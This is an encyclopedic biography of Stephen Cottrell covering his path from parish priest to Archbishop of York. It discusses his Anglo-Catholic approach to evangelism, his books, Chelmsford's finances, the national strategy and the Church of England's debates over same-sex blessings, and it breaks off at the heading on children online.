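# Stephen Cottrell: from parish priest to Archbishop of York

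## Parish priest, evangelist and author

Stephen Cottrell (born 31 August 1958) is a Church of England bishop who has been Archbishop of York, the Church's second most senior post, since July 2020. He became known for evangelism (telling people about the Christian faith and inviting them to join it) and has written more than 20 books, many of them short. From January 2025 to January 2026, while the Church had no Archbishop of Canterbury, he also carried out most of that archbishop's national duties.

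The Church of England divides the country into parishes, each with a church and normally a priest who has a duty of care towards everyone living there, churchgoer or not. Parishes make up dioceses, each led by a bishop, and in some large dioceses area bishops run parts of the diocese under the diocesan bishop. There are 42 dioceses, 30 in the southern province of Canterbury and 12 in the northern province of York. An archbishop heads each province and also runs a diocese. Canterbury ranks above York, but neither archbishop can manage another bishop's diocese. The General Synod, an elected body of bishops, clergy and lay people, is responsible for church law, but its main legislation needs Parliament's approval.

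Anglicans also differ by tradition. Evangelicals emphasise the Bible, preaching and personal conversion, while Anglo-Catholics emphasise priesthood, ritual and the sacraments, chiefly baptism and the eucharist (the service of bread and wine). People in the modern Church of England tend to think of evangelism as evangelical work. Cottrell is an Anglo-Catholic, and he spent much of his early career persuading his own wing of the Church to evangelise.

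### Education and ordination

Cottrell grew up in Leigh-on-Sea in Essex and went to Belfairs High School, a secondary modern (a state school for children who had not won a place at a grammar school). He then studied media at the Polytechnic of Central London, graduating in 1979. Few bishops have had that sort of education. At the press conference that introduced him as the next archbishop, he admitted to feeling "a little bit exposed" among colleagues who had had chances he had not (*Greater diversity in leadership, and the beauty of holiness*, Church Times, 2019). On the whole, he thought the difference was an advantage because it let him add a perspective they could not have.

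He has told the story of his conversion in more than one way. In 2019 he described weeping, as a 12-year-old, at the crucifixion scene in Franco Zeffirelli's *Jesus of Nazareth* on television. But the series dates from 1977, as the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales notes in *Jesus of Nazareth* (2019), and Cottrell was 18 when it was first broadcast, so the age and the film cannot both be right. He did not mention the film when he spoke to the General Synod in July 2025, in a speech the Church of England published as *Archbishop of York's Presidential Address to General Synod* (2025). He said he had grown up outside the Church and first stumbled on its message in childhood dreams. He was drawn in by a girl he fancied, who went to the church youth group, and by a sister who joined the Girl Guides and found faith there. The official biography on the Archbishop of York's website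 also credits church youth organisations. This account of a gradual conversion is better supported than the television story, and it is close to what he later taught about how most people come to believe.

His calling to the priesthood developed at St Margaret's, Leigh-on-Sea, under the priest Ernest Stroud. After the polytechnic he worked briefly in the film industry and at St Christopher's Hospice in south London, and in 1981 he entered St Stephen's House, an Anglo-Catholic theological college in Oxford. Ronald Bowlby, the Bishop of Southwark, ordained him deacon in July 1984 and priest in June 1985. Deacons can preach and help to lead worship, but only a priest can preside at the eucharist, pronounce God's forgiveness and give the blessing.

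### Parish, diocese and cathedral, 1984 to 2004

Cottrell's first post was a curacy, the training post for a new priest, at Christ Church and St Paul's in Forest Hill, south London. In 1988 he moved to Chichester as priest-in-charge of St Wilfrid's, a parish on the Parklands council estate. A priest-in-charge does the work of a vicar without a vicar's security of tenure. For five years he combined this with two jobs at Chichester Theological College, which the government listed in its announcement *Archbishop of York* (2019). As assistant director of pastoral studies he helped train future clergy for the practical side of parish life, and as tutor in apologetics he taught the reasoned defence of Christian belief.

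In 1993 Cottrell began working full-time on evangelism. The diocese of Wakefield in West Yorkshire, now part of the diocese of Leeds, appointed him missioner, a priest who helps parishes with evangelism, and bishop's chaplain for evangelism. Much of the work consisted of visits. In *From the Abundance of the Heart* (2006), he recalled meeting parochial church councils, the committees that run parishes alongside their priests, to talk about evangelism. After about ten minutes he would often change the subject to prayer.

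In 1998 he joined Springboard, the evangelism team of the Archbishops of Canterbury and York, as a missioner and consultant. The archbishops had set it up in the early 1990s, at the start of the Anglican Decade of Evangelism. Its members travelled the country to speak and to advise dioceses and parishes, so he was doing nationally what he had done in Wakefield. He was also a founding member of the College of Evangelists, through which the Church of England recognises and supports gifted evangelists. By his own count he spent nine years in Huddersfield, as the Church Times reported in *Cottrell appointed next Archbishop of York* (2019), and he began supporting its football team as well as Tottenham Hotspur.

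Cottrell became canon pastor and vice dean of Peterborough Cathedral in 2001. Canons are the senior clergy who run a cathedral with its dean. The canon pastor looks after the people who worship and work there, and the vice dean stands in when the dean is away. Cottrell left in 2004 to become Bishop of Reading.

### A Catholic case for evangelism

Cottrell first set out his position in a 1996 booklet, *Sacrament, Wholeness and Evangelism*, and then in *Catholic Evangelism* (1998), which Blackwell's lists at 64 pages. He wrote the second for Affirming Catholicism, a movement of Anglo-Catholics who support the ordination of women, and later became the movement's president. *From the Abundance of the Heart*, at 140 pages, explains his position more fully.

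In Vicky Walker's *Interview with the Archbishop of York on his new book, Dear England* (2021), Cottrell named the Anglo-Catholic slum priests of Victorian England as an early inspiration. He said they planted churches in the poorest parts of the new cities, though they never spoke of "planting" them. He also had a theological reason for evangelism, which he defined as the part of mission that brings people to faith in Christ. Without it, he warned, the rest of mission may cease to be specifically Christian, according to *From The Abundance of the Heart*, the Jesus4u website's study notes on the book. The notes describe his aim as proclaiming justice and joy rather than saving people from hell.

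Cottrell begins the book's argument with the way people tell their friends about a good film or their team's win, without demanding that the friends support the team. Christians who experience their faith as good, he argues, will talk about it in the same way. If they never do, he suggests, the likely reason is that they find church dull or that what happens on Sunday has nothing to do with Monday, and no technique will fix that: "You can't give what you haven't got." This explains the change of subject in those parish meetings. He says the chief reason many churches struggle with evangelism is that they are not places of prayer. He cites Brother Roger, the founder of the Taizé community in France, who said that people will come running to a church that prays, and adds that he has glimpsed this in his own ministry. This is testimony, and readers who know a prayerful congregation that is shrinking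 may want more evidence.

Cottrell believes that a church still needs to plan as well as pray. Drawing on a leadership programme from the diocese of Oxford, he distinguishes vision, which God gives, from purpose, the route a church chooses towards that vision, and strategy, the short-term steps along the way. He pictures a ladder against a wall, with the vision at the top, the ladder as the purpose and the rungs as particular objectives. He admits that management books are full of the same ideas, and that a ladder makes the growth of a church look tidier than it is.

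Cottrell's approach to evangelism is Catholic because he always treats the invitation to know Christ as an invitation into the common life of the Church. Another evangelist might ask for a private decision about Jesus and leave the question of church until later. Cottrell connects the two because he understands God as a community of persons (the doctrine of the Trinity) who wants to extend that community to everyone. People enter it through baptism and share the eucharist as members, so worship is part of evangelism and has its own chapter in the book. A congregation must therefore be worth joining, and his chapter on building a place where newcomers can learn comes before the one on making contact with them.

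He also thought that very few people have a sudden conversion and that most make a long journey. An anonymous Jesus4u reviewer of *From The Abundance of the Heart* praised the book's logical order and direct language, but was struck by "how much effort we will need to make for so few" who reach the end of that journey. In his 2025 address, Cottrell told the Synod that the water of faith is deep but that most people learn to swim in the shallows, with arm bands and an instructor, and he asked for parishes to become "schools for disciples".

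### Pilgrim

Cottrell has spent much of his life trying to revive catechesis, or instruction in the Christian faith, through courses. He co-wrote Emmaus, a course from the 1990s, and the Church Times calls him the lead author of Pilgrim, which the Church of England's publisher began publishing in 2013. Steven Croft, Paula Gooder and Robert Atwell wrote Pilgrim with him.

A Pilgrim group is small, and its leader need not be an expert. The first stage, Follow, is for people who know little or nothing about Christianity. It has four booklets of six sessions each. One covers the questions the Church asks candidates for baptism, such as whether they turn to Christ. The others cover the Lord's Prayer, the Commandments and the Beatitudes, the blessings with which Jesus opens the Sermon on the Mount. The second stage, Grow, is for those who want to continue, and has four more booklets on the creeds,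 the eucharist, the Bible, and the Church and the kingdom of God. In a typical session, members pray, read a Bible passage slowly, talk about what struck them, and then discuss a short essay.

Pilgrim's two stages together have 48 sessions. Alpha, the best-known evangelical course, lasts about ten weeks and centres each evening on a talk arguing for belief. Pilgrim relies much less on persuasion. Newcomers pray and read Scripture with other people before they have decided whether any of it is true, and they learn the texts they will meet again in church on Sunday. The drawback is that a group meeting weekly would need most of a year to finish.

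### Rest and leadership

Cottrell's preference for doing over arguing also shapes *Do Nothing to Change Your Life* (2007), the book that first brought him a wide readership. In a piece that Engage Sheffield reposted as *Do nothing to change your life!* (2008), he traced the idea to a school assembly for which he had prepared almost nothing. On a Monday morning at the start of Lent, he told seven or eight hundred teenagers that many of the world's problems come from an inability to sit still, then put a chair in the middle of the stage and sat on it in silence for a minute. They applauded, and he suggested that they try the same thing every day until Easter. He thought nobody needed to call it prayer. Cottrell (2023) retold the story in an Easter message, replacing the earlier version's mention of the PlayStation with TikTok and Instagram.

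In the book he argues that time-saving devices only raise expectations of how much a person can fit into a day. He recommends simple remedies, such as making real tea and coffee instead of instant, baking bread, having a long lie-in and turning the television off for an hour. He says that stopping is good for anyone's health, and that paying closer attention to each moment will also deepen Christians' relationship with God. Christian Today reported in *Bishop's Advice to Burnt-Out Nation* that he launched the book by handing out egg timers to commuters at his local station and asking them for three minutes of silence a day. In *The bishop and his daring suggestion*, the columnist Terence Blacker called the proposal braver than it looked in a country that worships professional success, but he teased Cottrell about the egg timers, saying that even relaxation now had to be "against the clock".

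John Sentamu, then Archbishop of York, announced that he would send Cottrell's book to every MP for the summer recess, according to the Anglican Communion News Service's *Archbishop of York urges MPs to 'Do Nothing To Change Their Lives'* (2007). In a sequel for Advent, Cottrell proposed cutting up the credit card and shortening the Christmas card list, according to the news service's *Christmas with a twist* (2008).

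*Hit the Ground Kneeling* (2008) applies the same theme to leadership. Cottrell reverses stock phrases about leaders, beginning with the one in the title. Someone who hits the ground running looks impressive, he writes, but there is "no guarantee that they are going in the right direction" (reprinted in Past Forward's *Hit The Ground Kneeling*, 2021). He meant the book for people who run a household or coach a football team as well as for clergy. It fits a little awkwardly with the ladders and objectives of two years before, although in both books leaders are supposed to pray before planning anything. Later, as Bishop of Chelmsford, he made a similar point to priests in the introduction to a booklet on leadership, which Psephizo printed in *Are clergy indispensable?*. He wrote that the Jesus of the gospels shows an "astonishing unavailability" and is constantly disappearing, sometimes to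 pray and sometimes just to get away, and concluded that Jesus was not an Anglican vicar.

### *On Priesthood*

Cottrell based *On Priesthood*, published in April 2020, on his charges, the addresses a bishop gives to people he is about to ordain. The book centres on five words for a priest in the Church of England's ordination service. Messenger, sentinel and steward date from Thomas Cranmer's service of 1550, and the Church added servant and shepherd in 1980, according to Hachette's page for *On Priesthood* (2020).

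Graham James (2020), a former Bishop of Norwich, reviewing *On Priesthood*, thought the chapter on the sentinel broke the most new ground. It came out of Cottrell's thesis for an MA at St Mellitus College, which he completed in 2019, and James found that it read more like an essay than an address. In it, Cottrell argues that a priest must look both at God, in prayer, and at the world, and cannot say anything prophetic about the world without looking at God. He proposes time spent looking at both as a performance indicator for clergy. The Tablet's Roman Catholic reviewer picked out Cottrell's line that priests do not do all the ministry but "ensure all the ministry is done".

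The sharpest criticism came from an evangelical, Andrew Atherstone, in *Stephen Cottrell's Ministry Manifesto*. Atherstone liked much of the book, including its joy, its insistence that clergy speak boldly about their faith, and above all its last chapter, about the desolation and fruitlessness Cottrell felt early in his ministry. But he thought the balance between the sacraments and the Bible was wrong. Cottrell calls absolution, the eucharist and blessing the most precious things of the gospel, while the Bible appears mainly as something to brood on and test ideas against. Atherstone objected that the New Testament letters to Timothy and Titus, which set out what a church leader should be, never mention the eucharist and emphasise teaching. He also disliked a custom Cottrell had introduced in Chelmsford of giving new priests bread and wine at their ordination. The Church of England had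 stopped handing over the chalice and plate in 1552, leaving the Bible as the only gift. Cottrell also claimed that just as many evangelicals as Catholics find their vocation makes most sense at the altar, but Atherstone said he had yet to meet any such evangelicals.

Atherstone also complained that Cottrell says much about announcing good news and little about guarding a congregation against false teaching, which priests promise to do when they are ordained. The two Anglican reviewers disagreed about Scripture, as James found the same pages "rich in scripture". Atherstone's point about false teaching is harder to answer, because a sentinel's role includes sounding the alarm. The omission is consistent with Cottrell's other writing, which has always tried to attract people rather than warn them.

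### Writing for people outside the Church

Several of his other books approach faith indirectly. *Christ in the Wilderness* (2013) is a set of reflections on paintings by Stanley Spencer, and the comedian Russell Brand asked to talk to Cottrell after reading it. *Striking Out* collects poems and stories from the Camino, the pilgrim route to Santiago de Compostela, which he has walked twice. He has also written *The Sleepy Shepherd* and *P is for Pilgrim* (2024) for children. In 2019 he told the press that for him being a Christian was not a matter of "giving intellectual assent to a number of abstract propositions". He said he had met Christ and found it beautiful, and he thought that music, art and literature would reach people whom argument would not.

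*Dear England* (2021) is his most direct attempt to reach readers who do not go to church. It began when a barista at Paddington Station asked him why he had become a priest. His short answer was that he believed in God and wanted to change the world. She had met two sorts of religious people, those for whom faith was a hobby and those who held it so tightly that they frightened everyone else away. In the book he argues for another way of being Christian.

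He begins with wonder, moves to Jesus as the "lens through which we see God", and treats the news of the resurrection as the reason Christianity had such an effect on the ancient world. He then turns to the country. He argues that in a culture of choice, people suppose that each of them has a private truth and that all is well so long as nobody gets hurt, but that no one can escape their neighbours. He told Walker that there is an "enlightened self-interest" in loving them, since a fairer society is a better one to live in, and gave vaccination as his example. An atheist could accept this argument, which makes it useful in a book like this but also limits it, because a reader can agree with all of it and feel no need of God. Cottrell seems not to mind, and tells readers openly that he is trying to convert them but will not think he has failed if they remain unconverted.

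Reviewers agreed that he writes accessibly. In UTU Sheffield's review of *Dear England*, Joe Forde compared the book with Rowan Williams's introduction to Christian belief, *Tokens of Trust*, and traced its politics to Roman Catholic social teaching, which stresses solidarity and the dignity of work. The Telegraph, quoted on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book, called it "very much a tome of our times", with its many references to Brexit and Covid.

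The most important doubt about *Dear England* came from Andrew Rumsey (2021), the Bishop of Ramsbury, in the Church Times. He found the book heartfelt and appealing but wondered whether it would ever reach its intended readers, a worry Cottrell himself admits to. The reception gives some grounds for this worry, since Rumsey and another admirer, the Baptist minister Paul Beasley-Murray, were both clergy writing in church newspapers. *Dear England by Stephen Cottrell* (Beasley-Murray, 2021) appeared in the Baptist Times. Beasley-Murray was at first surprised by how much of the book touched on politics, but he decided that younger readers might like this and bought copies for four of his grandchildren.

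## Bishop of Reading, Bishop of Chelmsford and Archbishop of York

### Reading, 2004 to 2010

Cottrell was not the first choice for Reading. The Bishop of Reading is an area bishop in the diocese of Oxford, responsible for Berkshire. In 2003 the Bishop of Oxford, Richard Harries, had chosen Jeffrey John, a canon of Southwark Cathedral. John was gay and had been with the same partner for 27 years. The relationship was by then celibate, as the Church requires of gay clergy, but he wanted to change its teaching. Christianity Today's *Jeffrey John withdraws acceptance of bishopric in Church of England* reported that several Anglican churches abroad, including Nigeria's, threatened to break off relations over his appointment.

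In England, nine diocesan bishops signed an open letter against the appointment. Ekklesia's *Bishops issue letter against appointment of gay theologian* (2003) called the letter an interference in another diocese's affairs without modern precedent. The Church of England Newspaper's *Parishes plan to turn the financial screw* reported that some Oxford parishes had warned they would stop paying their parish share, their contribution to the diocese. The Independent later reported in *Williams agreed to appoint gay bishop* that Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, had twice approved the choice by telephone. John withdrew on 6 July 2003.

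Cottrell had supported John's appointment, and when Downing Street announced his own in January 2004, he told a news conference in Reading that the Church should "listen more" to gay people, according to BBC News' *New Bishop of Reading revealed* (2004). Church leaders denied that they had picked a married father of three because of his sexuality. The conservative group Anglican Mainstream Oxford still said it was delighted and welcomed him as an evangelist and a teacher, in a statement that appears in VirtueOnline's *Church of England* (2004). Conservatives knew him from Springboard and from the Emmaus course, which about 3,000 churches used, and this probably mattered more to them than his views on John.

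Cottrell said he hoped to be "a focus for unity", as the Anglican Communion News Service reported in *Peterborough Cathedral's Canon Pastor, Stephen Cottrell, to be next Bishop of Reading* (2004). In practice he talked mostly about evangelism, which both sides wanted. The egg timers date from these years, as does his complaint in 2009 that the Church had become "just the Marks and Spencer option". He thought Jesus would be as likely to queue at Asda or Aldi, according to Christian Today's *Jesus would have shopped at Aldi, says bishop*. Evangelism gave a divided area something to do together, but it did not resolve the disagreement about sexuality.

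### Chelmsford, 2010 to 2020

Cottrell became Bishop of Chelmsford on 6 October 2010. The diocese covers Essex and east London and has more than three million people from almost every ethnic and faith group, according to the Diocese of Chelmsford's *Introducing Travelling Well Together*. While there, he also dealt with David Tudor, a priest whose abuse of girls later led to calls for Cottrell's resignation.

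His most pressing problem on arrival was that 47 per cent of the diocese's stipendiary clergy, who receive a living allowance and usually a house, were due to retire within ten years. In response, he encouraged parishes to join Mission and Ministry Units, voluntary groups that share clergy and other resources, and by early 2020, 57 per cent had joined one. Cottrell told the Church Times, in *Chelmsford to ask parishes to pay for priests* (2020), that no priest should ever work alone again, and admitted this was a "massive culture shock" for a Church whose clergy had led in isolation for centuries.

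The units were also meant to start new churches, which few parishes could do alone. The diocese expected 300,000 more residents within a decade and planned 101 new Christian communities, supported by a national grant of £3.85 million. Some had neither a church building nor a vicar. On the Barking Riverside development, a curate and his wife were building a congregation from groups of eight to 12 people. At Beam Park, a lay couple who had been missionaries in Uruguay were getting to know developers and councils. Cottrell argued that vicars were "a consequence of evangelism not a cause", and that Europe had become Christian through missionary movements, usually monastic ones.

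The diocese was meanwhile running out of money. For years it had balanced its budget with £3.1 million a year from the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's historic investments. The Commissioners then replaced that subsidy with one aimed at the poorest communities, and Chelmsford's payment fell to £1 million. Even with separate grants for new projects, the diocese had a deficit of at least £1 million. Parishes paid 92.59 per cent of the parish share the diocese needed in 2019, and 21 of them accounted for more than half of the shortfall.

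"If you want a priest you have to pay," Cottrell told his diocesan synod, the local equivalent of the General Synod, in November 2019. A full-time priest cost an average of £80,180 a year, including a share of central costs. When a post fell vacant, a parish or group of parishes that could not cover this would have to discuss alternatives, such as an unpaid priest or a licensed lay minister. He promised to spend all of the £1 million on reducing what the poorest parishes paid.

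James Lawson, who worshipped at All Saints' in Springfield, told the Church Times that the headline message had obscured this help for poorer parishes. He also feared that a priest responsible for more people would become "like a technician of the sacred". David Hague, a vicar in Romford whose parish always paid its share, accepted that the reckoning was overdue but asked how much of the diocese's overheads parishes should fairly pay. Cottrell told critics that the accounts left no room for disagreement, but although the accounts proved the deficit, they could not settle what share of the overheads was fair.

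In May 2020, with churches closed by the pandemic and Cottrell two months from leaving, the finance committee brought forward by four years a plan to cut the number of parish posts from 275 to 215, as the Church Times reported in *Chelmsford diocese set to cut 60 stipendiary posts* (2020). Archdeacons would grade the remaining posts green, amber or red, with no more than 150 in the protected green group. After Cottrell had gone, the diocesan synod formally approved a cut of 61 posts by the end of 2021 and possibly 49 more. Peter Hill, the acting bishop, said in *Chelmsford diocese to lose stipendiary clergy posts* (Church Times, 2020) that Covid had worsened the problem but not caused it, and that retirements and moves into vacant posts would account for most of the reduction.

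Cottrell did not cause the loss of subsidy, and planning for fewer posts had begun in 2011 because of the retirements. He had also brought in more new clergy. The diocese ordained an average of 31 curates a year between 2013 and 2019, compared with 19.5 between 2000 and 2012. It was training more priests while planning to cut posts, and his dean of ministry said it would be foolish to recruit people and then have no jobs for them.

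### Becoming Archbishop of York

A diocesan bishop takes office in several stages, and almost all the choosing happens in the first, when the Crown Nominations Commission consults the diocese and the wider Church and then votes in secret. For an ordinary diocese, the commission has 14 voting members: the two archbishops, six people elected by the General Synod and six from the diocese. A candidate needs 10 votes, according to the Church of England's *Crown Nominations Commission*. The Church of England's *Crown Nominations Commission Standing Orders of General Synod 136-141* (2019) sets out slightly different rules for York. The outgoing archbishop cannot attend, the bishops elect an extra member, and the prime minister appoints a lay person from the northern province as chair.

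The commission sends one name to the prime minister, who by convention passes it to the monarch. Joëlle Warren, its chair in 2019, said members had been excited by Cottrell's ideas about how the Church needed to change to grow. On 17 December that year, the government announced that the Queen had nominated him to succeed John Sentamu.

The next stage is the canonical election, in which an Act of 1533 requires the cathedral's College of Canons to elect the new bishop, but the monarch's permission to hold the vote comes with a letter naming the person to elect. York's canons usually meet in the Minster's chapter house, but they elected Cottrell by video conference on 11 June 2020 because of the pandemic, as York Minster recorded in *Election of Bishop Stephen Cottrell as the 98th Archbishop of York* (2020).

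The third step, confirmation of the election, is a court hearing that makes the candidate a diocesan bishop. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and other senior bishops sat as the Queen's commissioners and checked that everyone had followed the procedure. Their ruling gave Cottrell spiritual authority over the diocese, as the northern province's Vicar-General, one of its senior legal officers, explained in a text in Law & Religion UK's *Confirmation of the Election of the Archbishop of York*. The hearing took an hour on Zoom on 9 July 2020, and he was archbishop from that day. He did not need to be consecrated as a bishop, as a priest would have, because Rowan Williams had consecrated him in 2004.

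Enthronement, the last stage, is a public welcome that adds no legal power. Cottrell was enthroned in York Minster on 18 October before a small congregation and swore his oath on the York Gospels, a thousand-year-old manuscript. In his sermon he recalled William Temple, an earlier Archbishop of York who helped shape the post-war welfare state, according to *Cottrell steps into William Temple's shoes in York* (Church Times, 2020).

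The Archbishops of Canterbury and York are joint presidents of the General Synod and share the leadership of the Church of England. Each also presides over the choice of bishops in their own province. The Archbishop of Canterbury also leads the Anglican Communion, the worldwide family of Anglican churches, so an Archbishop of York can give more time to England. Cottrell promised to be a "voice for the North" and to speak about the wealth gap between north and south. He also wanted more diversity among church leaders. In 2015 he had told the Synod there was still racism in the Church, and in 2019 he said bishops should use their power over appointments to bring in a wider range of people.

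### The national strategy

Cottrell's main national job under Welby was to lead the Vision and Strategy group, which planned the Church's direction for the 2020s. The group called for a Church that was "simpler, humbler, bolder" and set three priorities. Every member should live as a missionary disciple, someone who practises and shares the faith in daily life. The Church should become younger and more diverse. A "mixed ecology" should be normal, with parishes working alongside other kinds of Christian community. Cottrell said in the Church of England's *Vision and strategy* that any churchgoer whose friend wanted to explore faith should be able to recommend somewhere local that would suit the friend.

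The strategy's two prominent targets were to double the number of children and young people who were active disciples by 2030 and to create 10,000 new Christian communities. The approach was similar to the one behind Chelmsford's 101 communities.

An archbishop cannot impose a plan on other dioceses, but national money can encourage them to adopt one. A 2015 report, *Resourcing the Future*, had already divided the Commissioners' grants between projects for growth and support for the poorest communities. Ian Paul, an evangelical Synod member who writes the blog Psephizo, argued in *The end of the road for C of E growth strategies?* that this gave the centre a new hold over diocesan policy, though not every diocese had made the changes it assumed. Under later guidelines (Church of England, 2024), a diocese still working out its plans could apply for short-term help or for particular programmes,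 while one with a complete strategy could receive a substantial nine-year grant, subject to regular reviews.

Opposition grew in the summer of 2021. John McGinley, a priest who promoted lay-led church planting, said that new churches could escape "key limiting factors" such as buildings, stipends and long college training. Many clergy thought the phrase described them. A campaign called Save the Parish began that August, led by the London rector Marcus Walker. It argued that the national Church and the dioceses were spending on projects and administrators while parishes lost their priests, and that the money should go to the parishes.

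Cottrell denied that there was a central plan to cut clergy. "No one wants to do this", he had written earlier that year about the reductions some dioceses were making, the Church Times reported. He also pointed out that archbishops have no power to make such cuts. Paul accepted this in *Is the Church of England on the brink of collapse?*, but thought Chelmsford's plans explained why people suspected him. The strategy's aims also included reviving the parish system, which answers the charge that he meant to abolish parishes. It does less to answer the complaint about money, because a parish with no priest and no project to propose gains little from a grant for new work.

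His successor in Chelmsford, Guli Francis-Dehqani, took a different approach. As she explained in the Diocese of Chelmsford's *Autumn leaves*, she decided against a central diocesan programme and told parishes that they could no longer expect the bishop or her staff to solve their problems, though they could count on support.

The results so far are modest. The Church counted just over a million regular worshippers in 2024, after several years of small increases, but still fewer than in 2019, and the number of children had not come close to doubling. Cottrell was more hopeful at the Synod in July 2025. He cited the Bible Society's *Quiet Revival* report, which found a sharp rise in churchgoing among young adults, and said that growth seemed strongest in churches with a depth of tradition or an increasingly diverse congregation. Other researchers doubted the report because the British Social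 Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, showed no such rise. The Church's own small increases also followed the end of lockdowns, so it is hard to credit them to the strategy.

### Same-sex relationships

In March 2017 Cottrell gave his fullest statement on same-sex relationships, in an address to the Chelmsford diocesan synod. Same-sex couples had been able to marry in England since 2014, though not in the Church of England. He said that much of society now saw the Church's position as immoral and that this damaged its mission. Condemning homophobia was little comfort to young gay Anglicans, he argued, while the Church forbade any sexual expression of a faithful relationship, and its opposition could "legitimise homophobia in others". He suggested prayers of thanksgiving for couples, perhaps with a eucharist, and said that people on either side of the argument were still faithful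 Anglicans. Some accounts say that he backed church celebrations of same-sex relationships in 2007, but the report they cite dates from March 2017.

He was more guarded when he became archbishop-designate in 2019. The Church Times quoted him as saying that the Church had to be for everyone, including those who found any change hard to contemplate. He expected Living in Love and Faith, the Church's long study of sexuality and marriage, to give people a vocabulary for the debate, and he was optimistic that they would stay together.

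In early 2023 the bishops proposed Prayers of Love and Faith, which clergy could choose to use with same-sex couples, and the Synod backed the proposal. Clergy began using the prayers in regular services that December. The Church's doctrine that marriage is between one man and one woman did not change.

Many conservatives thought the prayers contradicted that doctrine, and they objected particularly to Cottrell's defence of them. He said on Radio 4 that the bishops now believed sexual intimacy could belong in any permanent, faithful and stable relationship. Ian Paul stopped taking communion with him. Paul wrote in an open letter, *The problem with the C of E*, that Cottrell had eventually replied that he believed both this and the Church's doctrine, and saw no contradiction. The two are compatible if the doctrine only defines marriage. But the bishops had repeatedly said that sex belonged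 only within marriage, so Cottrell needed to say that this teaching had changed or explain why it did not count.

St Ebbe's, a large evangelical church in Oxford, redirected its payments to fund only ministry it approved of, according to Christian Today's *Evangelical church redirects payments after CofE gay blessing vote*. The church's rector, Vaughan Roberts, was one of the three people who signed Anglican Mainstream Oxford's welcome to Cottrell in 2004.

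Others thought the prayers offered too little. In November 2022, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of Cottrell's co-authors on Pilgrim, had declared his support for same-sex weddings in church. Campaigners objected that couples would receive a prayer during somebody else's service, and that a priest who married a same-sex partner could still lose the right to minister. Cottrell's argument from 2017 supports their objections, because a young gay Anglican would still hear that the Church did not regard same-sex relationships as equal to marriage.

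Cottrell wanted to go further, and in an interview in early 2025 he described a future in which same-sex couples could have separate services and clergy could marry same-sex partners, with provision for those who objected in conscience. Paul complained that Cottrell was treating the outcome as decided. The Church Times reported in *Hope for the Church in both tradition and diversity* (2025) that by July Cottrell was telling the Synod that it seemed "no nearer a settlement". He took some comfort that members had stayed together, and asked how many other organisations would go so far with such disagreement.

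That October the bishops concluded that both changes would need the Synod's full formal procedures. For the separate services, this meant a two-thirds majority among the bishops, the clergy and the laity, which supporters did not have. In February 2026 the Synod voted to end Living in Love and Faith without the settlement Cottrell had hoped for. Clergy can still use the prayers in regular services, although conservatives wanted them withdrawn. The Church has not authorised separate services or same-sex marriage for its priests.

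### The "Our Father" address

On 7 July 2023, between the vote on the prayers and their first use, Cottrell gave a presidential address to the Synod about the Lord's Prayer. He focused mainly on the word "our", arguing that people who say the prayer together are brothers and sisters, whether or not they like or agree with one another. He acknowledged in passing that "Father" was "problematic" for people whose own fathers had been destructive or abusive, and for anyone who had suffered under patriarchy.

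The press concentrated on that remark. Chris Sugden, chair of Anglican Mainstream, pointed out that Jesus had told his followers to pray to their Father, and asked whether the archbishop thought Jesus was wrong. He saw the comment as typical of church leaders who took their lead from culture instead of Scripture. Christina Rees, a longtime campaigner for women's ordination, replied that Cottrell had raised a live issue for many Christians. She saw the central question as whether God regards men as bearing the divine image more fully than women, and was certain that God does not.

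Cottrell had not suggested changing the prayer, and his argument depended on the word "Father", since people are brothers and sisters only if they have a parent in common. Sugden's question therefore missed his point. Rees's defence went further than Cottrell, who had spoken about the pain the word can cause, not about whether God is male.

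## The House of Lords, digital regulation and other public issues

### A seat in the Lords

As Archbishop of York, Cottrell sits by right in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament. He is one of 26 Lords Spiritual, the Church of England bishops who are members. The archbishops of Canterbury and York and the bishops of London, Durham and Winchester always have seats. The other 21 seats traditionally went to the longest-serving diocesan bishops. Under the Lords Spiritual (Women) Act 2015, women who become diocesan bishops take priority when one of these seats falls vacant, an arrangement that Parliament has extended to 2030, according to Psephizo's *Who are the bishops in the Church of England*.

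Cottrell entered the House of Lords under the older rule. He took his seat on 10 February 2014, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Archbishop of York*, after more than three years as Bishop of Chelmsford. That membership ended on 8 July 2020, the day before he became archbishop.

Bishops can speak, vote, question ministers and sit on committees like any other member. They have no party or whip, so a bishop's speech commits nobody else. They take turns reading the prayers that open each day's business. They leave the House when they retire from their dioceses, at 70 at the latest. According to *Lords Spiritual*, on the Church in Parliament website, they do not claim to represent anyone directly but try to speak for people of all faiths. Critics ask why a Church established in only one of the UK's four nations should have guaranteed places in a Parliament that legislates for all of them.

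Cottrell did his most sustained parliamentary work on the Select Committee on Communications, which he joined in about 2016. The work suited him because he had a degree in media studies. The committee takes evidence on broadcasting, the press and the internet, and publishes recommendations, which the government replies to but does not have to accept.

### Newspapers and confession

In December 2016 Cottrell spoke in a debate on press regulation. Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry into phone hacking had recommended in 2012 that newspapers regulate themselves through a body independent of both the industry and politicians. Most national papers instead joined IPSO, a regulator set up by the industry that did not seek official recognition. A smaller rival, Impress, had recognition but depended on money from a wealthy family's trust. Parliament had passed Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013,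 under which a publisher outside a recognised regulator might have to pay both sides' legal costs even if it won the case, but ministers had never brought the section into force.

Cottrell thought the carrot was "not very tasty" and the stick so severe that nobody was likely to use it, according to Church in Parliament's *in a 'post-truth' era, proper regulation can offer newspapers salvation* (2016). He wanted both sides to compromise and argued that proper regulation would be good for business. Teenagers in Macedonia had been making money from invented pro-Trump stories, and many people now got their news from Facebook. He said readers would look for someone they could trust, and a newspaper that checked its facts and accepted an independent regulator could make that its selling point.

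Cottrell compared a newspaper's correction to a Christian's confession, which involves self-examination, contrition and a change of behaviour. Contrition, he said, meant giving an apology roughly the same prominence as the mistake, and he complained that newspapers usually printed theirs in the corner of an inside page. He cited the Muslim Council of Britain's concern that mainstream reporting about Muslims was adding to hostility towards them. He also gave a lighter example from his own Advent book, in which a character who hates Christmas refuses to send cards. A newspaper attributed the character's view to Cottrell and reported that a bishop was telling people not to send cards, though the book did recommend a shorter Christmas card list.

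Lord Keen, replying for the government, said it was consulting because it too saw a need for compromise. Cottrell was right about the penalty in Section 40, which never came into force and which Parliament repealed in 2024. His commercial argument has not persuaded the industry. Most national papers have stayed with IPSO, and a few handle complaints themselves.

### Children online

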